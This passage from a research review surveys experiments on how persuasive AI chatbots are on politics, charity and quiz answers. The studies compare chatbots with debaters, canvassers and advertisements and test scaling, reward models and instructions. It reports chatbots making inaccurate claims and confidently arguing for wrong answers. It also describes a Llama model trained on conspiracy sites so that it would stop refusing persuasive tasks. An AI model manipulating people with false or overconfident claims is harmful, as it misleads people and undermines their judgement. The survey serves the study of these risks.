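Comparing the randomly assigned groups is more reliable. At the follow-up, the gap between them was about 0.7 points, 26% of its original size and too small to distinguish from zero. The result for votes was odd, because the gap in the share choosing Harris was still 3.0 percentage points, almost as large as at the start, while the gap in the share choosing Trump had disappeared. A quarter or a third of the US effect may therefore have lasted a month, but these data are weak evidence that it did. The five-to-ten-month follow-up on British policies, where 14% of a much larger effect remained, is stronger evidence that some AI persuasion lasts.

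### How accurate the arguments were

Lin and colleagues used another AI model, from Perplexity, to score the chatbots' statements from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). In the US experiment, the pro-Trump AI scored 22.5 points lower than the pro-Harris AI. The AI arguing for the more right-wing candidate also scored lower in Canada and Poland, by about 5 and 6 points. To test whether the US gap was specific to one system, the researchers gave the opening texts of 400 participants to twelve other models. The pro-Trump replies were less accurate with all twelve.

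The model's scores agreed fairly well with human judgement. On 207 news articles, its ratings correlated at 0.79 with the average rating of three professional fact-checkers, whose ratings correlated at only 0.62 with one another. A balanced group of Democrats and Republicans agreed on average with the model's verdict on all 80 chatbot statements they saw.

Yet one referee asked whether praise of a candidate's competence is a factual claim at all. In the published examples, the model gave 0 out of 100 to a paragraph about Harris's transparency, largely because it was "subjective and heavily biased", and 0 to a similar one about Trump's integrity. The scores therefore mix falsehood with one-sidedness, which makes the absolute numbers hard to interpret. This doesn't obviously explain the gap between the candidates, because each AI was arguing for one candidate.

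In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, Vargiu and Nai (2025) warned that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in the models' information, even when the models are instructed to be truthful. But inaccuracy did not seem to make the chatbots more persuasive. The pro-Trump AI was no more persuasive than the pro-Harris one, and conversations about policy were both more accurate and more persuasive than conversations about character. The AI's truthfulness was not randomly varied, so these are only correlations.

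### Facts, tailoring and conversation

In Canada and Poland, the researchers instructed some of the chatbots not to use facts or evidence. The gap between the opposing AIs fell from 10.0 points to about 4 in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2 in Poland. A referee objected that the instructions also banned "rationality" and "critical thinking", and called them "extremely lobotomizing". The researchers replied with samples of the restricted AI's writing, including a comparison of Carney to a ship's captain in turbulent waters. The samples are coherent, but the objection has merit because the restricted AI also used fewer counterarguments and asked fewer questions that would make people think. The drop therefore reflects the loss of reasoned argument as a whole, not just of facts.

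Tailoring arguments to the individual seems to matter less. When the Polish AI was told to make arguments that would appeal to voters in general, its effect fell by 1.6 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 6.0 to a rise of 2.9. The interval includes no change, but also a loss of more than half the effect.

Two other studies make it less likely that tailoring has a large benefit. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages using data about each reader. These messages were persuasive, but not detectably more so than untargeted ones. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tested both tailoring and interaction, which in theory persuades people by making them think an issue through. Neither was clearly more persuasive than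 a generic message. Lin and colleagues never compared their chatbots with a written text making the same case, so their results can't show how much the conversation itself contributed.

### What happens when researchers pool the studies

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The pooled difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans was 0.02 standard deviations (Hedges' g), which was not distinguishable from zero. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 30, that would be 0.6 points.

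The average of 0.02 compares AI with human persuaders or human-written messages, so it doesn't show that AI fails to persuade. It would be near zero whether both persuaded strongly or neither did. The results behind the average also disagree. The reported I² is 76%, which means that about three quarters of the variation between the estimates goes beyond what sampling error would explain. The average is therefore a poor guide to how any particular model would perform in any particular setting.

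The studies are also old for this field. Hölbling and colleagues ended their search in May 2025, and some of their estimates involve models as old as GPT-3. Two of the twelve estimates use people's ratings of how effective a message seemed, which predict persuasion badly. Nearly half of the participants come from the experiments by Chen and colleagues. Together, the AI model, the subject and the type of conversation accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. But a statistical model with that many categories can fit 12 numbers well by chance, and none of the three factors had a significant effect on its own.

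### From opinions to actions

Lin and colleagues have no evidence on how anyone voted. They debriefed participants before the election to avoid influencing its result, which was ethical but ruled out measuring an effect on real votes. They also conceded to a referee that it would be a major challenge to get a campaign's opponents, whose preferences moved most in the study, to talk to its chatbot.

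The British petition experiments did measure real actions, and the strategies' effects on opinions were uncorrelated with their effects on signing. Other research suggests that what people say they will do can be a poor guide to what they do. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a review by Huang and Wang of 121 randomised experiments, with 53,977 participants, that compared AI with human communicators. AI did as well as humans at changing attitudes and behaviour but worse at changing intentions, so measuring only intentions would have made AI look less persuasive than it was.

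Commercial choices can shift much further than votes. In an April 2026 experiment, 61% of participants chose a sponsored book after a persuasive chat with an AI, compared with 22% when sponsored books were placed in search results as usual. That 39-point difference is about four times the largest first-round vote shift in Canada or Poland. Someone choosing a book usually has no existing loyalty and loses little by taking a suggestion. They can also act on the advice immediately, whereas a voter may have weeks to forget the conversation or hear the other side.

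## What makes an AI system more persuasive, and do the gains level off?

Larger language models have been better than smaller ones at most tasks, and only a few companies can afford to build the largest. If persuasiveness kept rising with size, those companies would gain an advantage nobody else could match. But a developer can also train a model specifically to persuade, or give it better instructions or information about the person it is talking to, all of which cost far less.

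### Bigger models and single messages

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 models in an experiment with 25,982 US adults in April and May 2024. Twenty-two were open models, which anyone can download, ranging in size from 70 million to 72 billion parameters, the values a model learns during training. The other two, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were leading commercial models whose sizes are secret. The researchers gave all the open models the same further training, on 10,000 examples of following instructions, so that differences at this stage would not distort the comparison.

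Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten issues, such as border restrictions and assisted suicide. Participants read one message, or none if they were in the control group, and then answered four questions about the issue.

Messages from a model of average size raised agreement by 5.8 percentage points on the opinion scale, and each tenfold increase in size was associated with another 2.9 points. Additional parameters therefore help less as models grow. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters adds 2.9 points, but another 63 billion adds only about 0.8. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were not detectably more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

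The researchers scored the messages for length, readability, and moral and emotional language to find out why larger models did better, but none of these predicted persuasiveness. A simpler score, with one mark each for writing legibly, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side, did predict it. Models that averaged 2 or less out of 3 had no estimated effect on opinions, and the models that lost marks tended to be small. Once the researchers accounted for this score, model size made no detectable difference. The two commercial models already had full marks, so if larger models are more persuasive because they score higher, making them even larger would add little.

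The evidence for that explanation is only suggestive, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge. They did not preregister the analysis and could not randomly assign models' scores. A small model that drifts off topic may also argue badly in ways the score doesn't measure, so adjusting for the score would also remove some of the effect of bad arguments.

### Why the same results fit different curves

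Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) first released these results in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, which reported both a "log scaling law" and an "imminent ceiling". Those phrases describe different curves. On a logarithmic curve, every tenfold increase in model size adds the same amount of persuasiveness, so the gains never stop, but each equal gain requires a larger increase in size. If there is a ceiling, each tenfold increase eventually adds less than the one before, and the total approaches a limit.

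It can be very hard to tell which curve a set of results follows. Here are two invented ones, with size in billions of parameters:

logarithmic effect = 6 + 2.77 × log₁₀(size ÷ 10)

flattening effect = 12 ÷ (1 + (10 ÷ size)^0.434)

| Size (billions of parameters) | Logarithmic curve (points) | Flattening curve (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
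| 1,000 | 11.5 | 10.6 |
| 10,000 | 14.3 | 11.4 |
| 100,000 | 17.1 | 11.8 |

Between 1 and 100 billion parameters, the curves are at most 0.1 points apart. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting a difference that small would take about 500,000 people per group, even with a good opening question. At 10 trillion parameters the curves are almost 3 points apart, but a researcher without a model that large can't test for that difference.

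For the published version of the single-message study, the researchers fitted five curves to their results. The best fit was a log-logistic curve, the same type of flattening curve as the one above. When they predicted each AI model's result from those of the others, the average error was 1.40 for the log-logistic curve, 1.47 for the logarithmic curve and 1.51 for a power law, which also keeps rising. A standard statistical measure of fit favoured the log-logistic curve somewhat more clearly.

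The log-logistic curve and the power law differed much more in their forecasts than in their errors. Under the log-logistic curve, a model ten times larger than one with 300 billion parameters would be less than 1 point more persuasive, and a model a hundred times larger would be 1.25 points more persuasive. The power law put the possible gain as high as 5 points. A slightly better fit within the tested range is only weak evidence for either forecast over the other.

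The data are also sparsest for the largest models, where any flattening matters most. Only the two commercial models had more than 72 billion parameters, and Hackenburg and colleagues deliberately guessed low in putting their size at 300 billion. Unconfirmed reports suggested about 1.7 trillion, which would make the flattening sharper. The models' developers also didn't disclose how they had trained them. If that training made the models less persuasive, the curve would flatten for a reason unrelated to size. The researchers thought this unlikely, partly because both models wrote every political message requested. However, their next study found that a company's training can matter more than size.

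### Four ways to make a chatbot more persuasive

That study was *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which *Science* published in December 2025. Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments in which British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Some took part more than once, so the 76,977 responses came from 42,357 people. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

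Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation, and their opinions moved less. A message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points on a 0–100 scale, and a conversation with it moved them by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points and a conversation added 3.6. An earlier, smaller study by Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from interaction.

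Most of that advantage had gone a month later. The effect of a GPT-4o conversation had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2, and that of the message from 6.1 to 3.0. These follow-up estimates are imprecise, so one format could still have been a point or so ahead. In a second round of GPT-4o conversations, on a much wider range of issues, 42% of the effect persisted, compared with 36% in the first. The researchers measured the other gains immediately after the conversation, so the study can't show whether they would fade in the same way.

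| Change to the AI system | Extra effect on a 0–100 scale (95% interval) |
| --- | --- |
| Ten times more computing power, open models with identical later training | 1.8 (1.4 to 2.3) |
| Ten times more computing power, models with their developers' own training | 0.3 (−1.2 to 1.9) |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.5 (2.9 to 4.1) |
| Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.3 (−0.2 to 0.7) |
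| Choosing the most promising reply, open models | 2.3 (1.9 to 2.8) |
| Choosing the most promising reply, commercial models | 0.6 (0.2 to 1.1) |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence instead of a basic instruction | 2.3 (1.8 to 2.8) |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 (0.2 to 0.6) |

**Size.** This time the researchers measured scale by the computing power used in a model's initial training, which depends on the amount of text as well as the number of parameters, so the gains are not directly comparable with the 2.9 points from the single-message study. Persuasiveness clearly rose with scale among models with identical later training, but there was no reliable trend among models that companies had trained in their own ways. For example, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were trained with an estimated 5 and 12 times as much computing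 power.

Using data from all the models, the researchers forecast that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add 3.2 points. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o had added slightly more, with no known increase in scale.

The forecast assumes a logarithmic curve, but here too the shape is uncertain from the data. Among the open models with identical later training, a more flexible curve predicted results left out of the fitting somewhat better, but not by enough for the researchers to drop the simpler one. The largest Llama model had almost six times the computing power of the next largest and was 0.75 points more persuasive. The logarithmic curve predicts a gain of 1.4 points, but the margin of error on the observed gain is about 1.3 points either way, so the result is consistent with either a steady rise or a curve that is starting to flatten.

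The researchers tried two ways of training open models to persuade. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, and it made no detectable difference. The second used a reward model, a separate model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

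The reward model raised the effect of a small, 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 5.9 points to 9.0, about the same as the older version of GPT-4o. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg said that fine-tuning can make even very small, easily obtained models as persuasive as "massive, proprietary AI systems". However, the reward model choosing the replies was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the complete system was not small. It was also still less persuasive than the March 2025 GPT-4o.

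The reward model helped commercial models much less. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the best and worst of the 12 replies differ less. They also note that their reward model chose only among replies written under the same instruction. A system that could switch strategy during the conversation might gain more.

In each conversation, the researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight instructions. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. The most effective was to present plenty of facts and evidence. Telling stories and describing what other people think did no better than the basic instruction. Tying the issue to the listener's moral values did worse, as did deep canvassing, which means drawing out the person's views at length before making an argument. These two strategies might work better for human persuaders,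 since people may see an AI as less empathic.

Instructions that produced more factual claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per claim. This doesn't prove that each extra claim adds 0.3 points, because the instructions also changed other things about the conversations. The best instruction for one model doesn't always suit another. When Chen and colleagues used the same facts-and-evidence instruction with newer models, it seemed to help Claude and Grok but nearly halved GPT-5's effect.

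**Personalisation.** The models sometimes received the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also nine details such as age and party. This produced a real but small gain of 0.43 points. On the assumptions used earlier, an experiment would need roughly 27,500 people per group to detect a gain of that size reliably, which may be why Hackenburg and Margetts, among others, had found no clear benefit. The study rules out a large benefit only from the kind of information it supplied. A company might know much more than a few survey answers about someone who has used its chatbot every day for years.

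### The cost in accuracy

The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. It scored 81% of them above 50 out of 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

Several changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Its overall accuracy was also about 13 percentage points lower than the older, less persuasive version's. For the open models, the reward model reduced the share of accurate claims by about 2 points.

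But a model can be more persuasive without being less accurate. Among the open models with identical later training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 5 points without changing persuasiveness. The trade-off seems to come from some methods of increasing persuasion, especially those that make a model produce more claims. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the facts-and-evidence instruction, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise, and may have run out of things it could state reliably.

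If so, the errors would be a side effect, not the reason for the extra persuasion. To check, the researchers told one model to make up information. This did not make it more persuasive, but the test was weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. They also compared all the experimental conditions, holding the total number of claims constant, and found no sign that more false claims meant more persuasion. Both results suggest that the errors are a side effect, but neither rules out that a well-chosen lie could persuade.

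### Combining the most effective methods

A campaign or government that wanted to persuade people would use every method at once. Trying hundreds of combinations and reporting the best one would tend to overestimate the effect, because the top scorer in a noisy test has usually been lucky as well as good (the "winner's curse"). To avoid this, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to predict how persuasive each conversation would be from data on *other* conversations. They then measured how much opinions had actually moved in the 500 conversations with the highest predictions.

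The effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who had initially disagreed with the AI's position, it was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2. These conversations contained 22.5 factual claims on average, four times the usual number. Of those claims, 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% overall. With only 500 conversations, the 15.9-point estimate could easily be off by 1.5 points.

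### Newer results, and what a flat curve would mean

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (October 2026), Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues tested several stages of training separately. Their 835 US participants read texts on ten political issues. The researchers first trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on conspiracy websites, mainly to stop it from refusing to write persuasive texts. They then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments. Finally, they used preference optimisation, training the model on pairs of arguments to favour the one that had changed people's opinions more.

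The imitation stage increased the average change in opinion by 73%, but preference optimisation added almost nothing. This looks like the reverse of the British results, where imitation did not help. One possible reason is that the model trained on conspiracy websites wrote poor arguments at first, so imitation had more to improve. The studies also used different training examples, and one tested short texts while the other tested conversations.

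The lack of a gain from preference optimisation is weak evidence that the method doesn't work. With about 175 people per group, the experiment could have missed a gain almost as large as the one from imitation. The preference pairs came from the same collection of arguments as the imitation stage, so the model may have had little left to learn from them. The result also warrants caution because GPT-4's texts moved opinions no more than neutral texts did, whereas most other experiments have found similar models persuasive.

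Other recent work suggests that AI systems are still becoming more persuasive. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports experiments on nine controversial topics in which models with greater general capability were considerably more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues have also found that newer models can out-persuade expert debaters. Neither result isolates the effect of size, because newer and more capable models also differ in their training. Developers still have new training methods to try. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes one that rewards a model after every turn based on how far a simulated listener's beliefs have moved. The listeners were other AI models, so the results don't show how well the method would work on people.

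If persuasiveness stops rising with model size, that will show only that one method has stopped producing gains under one set of conditions. In the single-message study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a ceiling of about 12 points for models without persuasion training, and noted that such training might raise it. In the British experiments, the reward model made the two Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive, but someone who had tried only supervised fine-tuning might have concluded that they were already as persuasive as they could be.

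## Do AI systems persuade better than people and campaign advertisements?

Instead of using a chatbot to persuade a voter, a campaign could send a volunteer to talk to her or show her an advertisement. Early studies mostly compared AI with ordinary members of the public. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 participants debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human in 64.4% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. But the humans had no financial reason to try hard, and skilled people might have done much better.

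Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave the humans a better chance in the British contest described earlier, which they reported in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. They released the results in June 2026, and in November they added the long follow-up and narrowed the title to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Over four studies, 6,923 participants held 18,978 conversations. The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and in the opinion studies the researchers told all of them to use facts and evidence.

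### From online workers to world champions

The AI first competed against 132 ordinary Prolific workers, who could earn a £10 bonus by finishing in the top tenth. To find better amateurs, the researchers ran a separate tournament in which 1,154 workers held 9,475 conversations over four rounds. They invited roughly the top 10% to face the AI, and 87 did.

All 56 elite debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policy proposals by voting for those they expected to argue best, and did about eight hours of paid research. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The four best persuaders in each of these three groups won between £250 and £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus of about £8 per conversation,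 which depended on how their results compared with the AI's.

| Human persuaders | People | Hourly pay | Effect against the control group, 0–100 scale (95% interval) | AI's lead (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | £12 | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
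| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

World-class debaters did only about a point better than the winners of a three-week online tournament, and the intervals for the two groups overlap.

The first four rows compare each group with the AI's average over three studies, about 13 points. The last row uses only AI conversations from the same study. This puts the debaters 6.0 points behind the AI before coaching, instead of 4.6, because the AI did better in the first two studies than in the third. The 6.0 figure is fairer for this comparison because participants were randomly assigned to a debater or the AI during the same weeks.

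The AI also led on each of the ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

### Did any individual beat the AI?

To check whether any individual outperformed the AI, the researchers estimated a separate effect for every human persuader in the first two studies. This gave 318 estimates for 275 people, because 43 debaters took part twice. None exceeded the AI's average of 13.9 points in those studies. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater.

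That result is a little less striking than it sounds, because each debater held only about 18 conversations in the first study. If opinions vary as much as in the earlier worked example, with a standard deviation of 18 points after adjustment, a debater's average would typically be off by about 4 points by chance. The researchers allowed for this with a standard method that moves each debater's estimate towards the group average, and moves it further when there are fewer conversations. The method would have lowered the estimate for an exceptional persuader as well as for debaters who were just lucky.

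They also repeated the analysis without the pulling. Three of the 318 estimates were then significantly higher than the AI's, by the usual test for one person considered alone. If everybody had exactly matched the AI, luck would have produced about 16 such cases. So there is no sign of an exceptional persuader among them, and the differences between persuaders within a group were small. But an individual who was a point or two better than the AI could still have gone unnoticed.

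### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

Chess and Go players have improved by studying programs that beat them. Before a second study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters a similar chance to learn from the AI. In two four-hour sessions, the debaters could practise against it, read its instructions and see how much each of their conversations had changed the participant's view. They could also choose any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written there.

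After coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only about 1 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5). All the returning debaters were coached, so even this small gain might have come from practice, or from better debaters being more eager to return.

The second study also made some of the AI persuaders reply about as slowly and briefly as the debaters had in the first. In the first study, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and began almost instantly. In the second, the restricted AI persuaders had to wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep to an average of about 51 words.

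Getting the length right took some work, because the models followed word limits only loosely. Each day the researchers calculated a new target from the messages so far:

new target = (intended average − share of study completed × average so far) ÷ (1 − share of study completed)

For example, if a model averaged 61 words over the first half of the study, its target for the second half would be (51 − 0.5 × 61) ÷ 0.5 = 41 words.

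The handicap removed the AI's lead over the coached debaters. The difference between the slowed AI and the debaters was 0.0 points, with an uncertainty interval of about 1.7 points either way. Without the handicap, the AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the slowed version.

Participants were randomly assigned to the slowed AI, so the handicap must have caused the drop. But the AI's messages were both shorter and delayed, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Shorter messages leave less room to give evidence, explain an argument or answer an objection, while waiting a minute and a half for each reply may make people lose interest. A study that varied length and delay independently would show which mattered more.

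### Are facts the reason for the lead?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI persuades better because it can fit more information into a conversation. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across the human and AI groups in the first two studies, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Participants' ratings also fit this explanation. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments, and of how much they had learned, by about 12 points each, roughly twice as much as it lowered their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was.

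This correlation is easy to overinterpret because there were only four human groups, and the groups that made more claims also differed in skill, preparation and pay. The ratings may also partly reflect how far people had already changed their minds.

The number of claims does not seem to explain why the slowed AI only tied with the coached debaters. The researchers plotted claims on a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling adds the same amount. Going from 12 claims per conversation to 37 added 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. At that rate, the debaters' 54% increase in claims after coaching should have added about 1.6 points, which is consistent with what happened. But coaching took them only from about 3 claims to about 4.6, so the slowed AI, with 12, should have beaten them by about 3.6 points.

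The debaters seem to have been more persuasive per claim than the AI. They may have chosen better facts, or persuaded people in ways that a count of claims doesn't capture. When the researchers compared humans and AI at equal numbers of claims, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive, with an interval that just includes zero. With the slowed AI excluded from the data, humans were 0.9 points less persuasive, which is also not a clear difference. The quantity of information probably explains a large part of the AI's advantage, but the experiment doesn't show that adding facts alone to a conversation would produce the same gain.

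### Persuading people of true and false answers

Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, calls the idea that facts are what persuade people "good news for human reasonableness" in a commentary quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*. He argues that if persuasion requires evidence, what people can come to believe will depend on what someone can reasonably claim about the world.

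Quiz questions are a better test of persuasion than policy debates, which rarely have a correct answer. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people ten questions with two possible answers each, on trivia, common misconceptions and forecasts, and paid them for correct answers. Some worked alone, and the others chatted during the quiz with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader who was paid for winning them over. For each question, software randomly assigned the persuader, human or AI, to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

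Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. Claude's lead was 3.5 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and 10.3 when it argued for the wrong one.

| Quiz takers' partner | Correct answers when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
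| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Nobody | 70.2% | 70.2% |

The results partly support Stafford, because most people still resisted the wrong answers. But Claude lowered its quiz takers' accuracy by about 15 percentage points, twice as much as the human persuaders did. People working alone already got 70% right, so accuracy had much more room to fall than to rise, and the results don't show that AI is better at lying than at telling the truth.

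In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 had no clear overall advantage over the human persuaders from the first study, though it did better than them when arguing for wrong answers. The comparison was indirect, because the humans and DeepSeek were tested in separate studies, and it covered only the types of question the two studies shared.

Claude's advantage over the human persuaders also shrank by about 1 percentage point with each question, from about 13 points at the start of the quiz to about 4 by the tenth question. Most of the decline came from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers followed Claude's advice 72.6% of the time before they had confidently rejected one of its false answers and 60.5% of the time afterwards. There was no such drop for human persuaders. This suggests that people can learn to distrust an unreliable chatbot within a single session, at least on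 questions where they sometimes know the right answer.

Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders wrote 14, so Claude faced fairly weak competition even though the humans had money at stake. Length didn't clearly explain Claude's lead once the researchers accounted for other features of the text. The only feature that did was Claude's greater use of words such as "absolutely" and "completely". That analysis was exploratory, and such words may just accompany other things that make a message convincing. Still, a chatbot that sounds certain about a wrong answer is harder to reconcile with the hopeful view that AI persuades people with facts.

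### Donations and lasting effects

In the fourth study of the British contest, eighteen canvassers from the firm AppcoUK tried to persuade people to give to Save the Children, for which the firm had raised £824,297 between 2016 and 2023. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to explain concretely what a donation would achieve, because in the petition experiments, facts about an issue had been a weak way of getting people to act.

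Participants who talked to the AI gave 17.2 pence more on average than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.4 pence more. The 10.8 pence difference between the AI and the canvassers is well established, with an interval of 6.4 to 15.1 pence. The researchers' summary that the AI was nearly three times as effective is much less precise. The interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 0 to 12.8 pence, so the ratio could be almost anything above about one and a half.

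The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher after talking to the AI, and those who gave also gave more. The canvassers had experience with this charity, but giving away part of an unexpected pound is easier than setting up a monthly payment from one's own bank account.

In the September 2026 follow-up, the same people received another £1 and the same choice. After a median of four and a half months, the AI's effect on donations was no longer detectable. A median of ten months after the first two studies and five months after the canvassers' study, most of the AI's effect on opinions had also faded, and its lead over the human persuaders had shrunk from about 5.6 points to 1.5. The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up. For a campaign, the lead matters most in the last days before a vote, when it has little time to shrink.

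### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

An older Claude model was only as persuasive as a campaign advertisement in the 2025 minimum-wage experiment. Chen and colleagues then tested newer models in two experiments, with 12,988 participants in August 2025 and 6,157 in November. Only the August experiment included an advertisement, and only on one issue: whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents.

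The 43-second video in favour raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points. The four chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average, and each did better than the video. Slightly more people failed to answer the final question after a chat than after the video, but the difference was little more than 1% of participants, which is too small to explain the chatbots' 7-point lead.

The evidence on the minimum wage is weaker. A technical fault showed a blank page to participants who should have seen the advertisement, so the researchers used the result from their earlier experiment, in which the advertisement had moved 9.7% of people, and reweighted it to match the new participants' politics, age and other characteristics. This reduced the advertisement's estimated effect to 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. Without the adjustment, the AI's apparent lead would be 3.9 points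 instead of 7.7.

The format may also explain much of the advantage. Participants could chat for more than eight minutes, and the chatbots typically wrote over 600 words, whereas a 43-second video has time for perhaps 110. Converted from the five-step agreement scale to a 100-point scale, the chatbots' lead over the immigration video was about 4 points. In the large British experiments, a conversation with an AI moved opinions about 3 points more than a written message from the same AI, so much of the chatbots' lead could come simply from holding a conversation. Testing whether AI also argues better than the people who make advertisements would require a different comparison, such as one between the original 43-second video and a version with an AI-written script.

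### Which model is most persuasive?

Chen and colleagues found that, averaged over everything they tested, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, with GPT and Gemini in between. The order was similar in both experiments. In the second, the chatbots always argued against the participant's existing view, and the models' effects depended heavily on their instructions.

| Model | Basic instruction to persuade (percentage points) | Instruction to use facts and evidence (percentage points) | Both together (percentage points) |
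| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

GPT-5 ranked first with the basic instruction and last with the other one. A ranking of models therefore partly reflects how well each model suits the instructions the researchers chose.

Most of these estimates have standard errors of 3 to 5 points because the effects varied between issues and between the two sides. The gains for Claude and Grok could easily be due to chance. The loss for GPT is more credible because GPT-4.1's effect also fell in the first experiment, from 17.1 points with the basic instruction to 12.7 with the other. On the minimum wage alone, where the second experiment's estimates are more precise, Claude's effect of 16.7 points was clearly larger than Grok's 10.7 but not clearly larger than GPT-5's 14.5.

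Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for the use of ten strategies. Naming sources and giving numbers had almost no association with how much participants' views changed, which complicates the account of persuasion by facts. Suggesting an action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest association, and GPT-5 did that unusually often under the basic instruction. Contradicting the participant was associated with smaller changes. These are correlations, and cause may run the other way, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest an action to someone who is already being persuaded and to keep arguing with someone who isn't.

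Every AI in the contest with the debaters, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, received the facts-and-evidence instruction. If that instruction made GPT-5.4 less persuasive, as it did GPT-5, the AI side could have won by more without it.

### Conditions that favoured the chatbot

If an AI persuades better than people because it writes faster, its lead should be smaller in a spoken conversation. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, but people usually speak at around 150, and an AI can't talk much faster than that without becoming hard to follow. None of these experiments tested this prediction. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, which suggests that a human face and voice alone would not change the result much.

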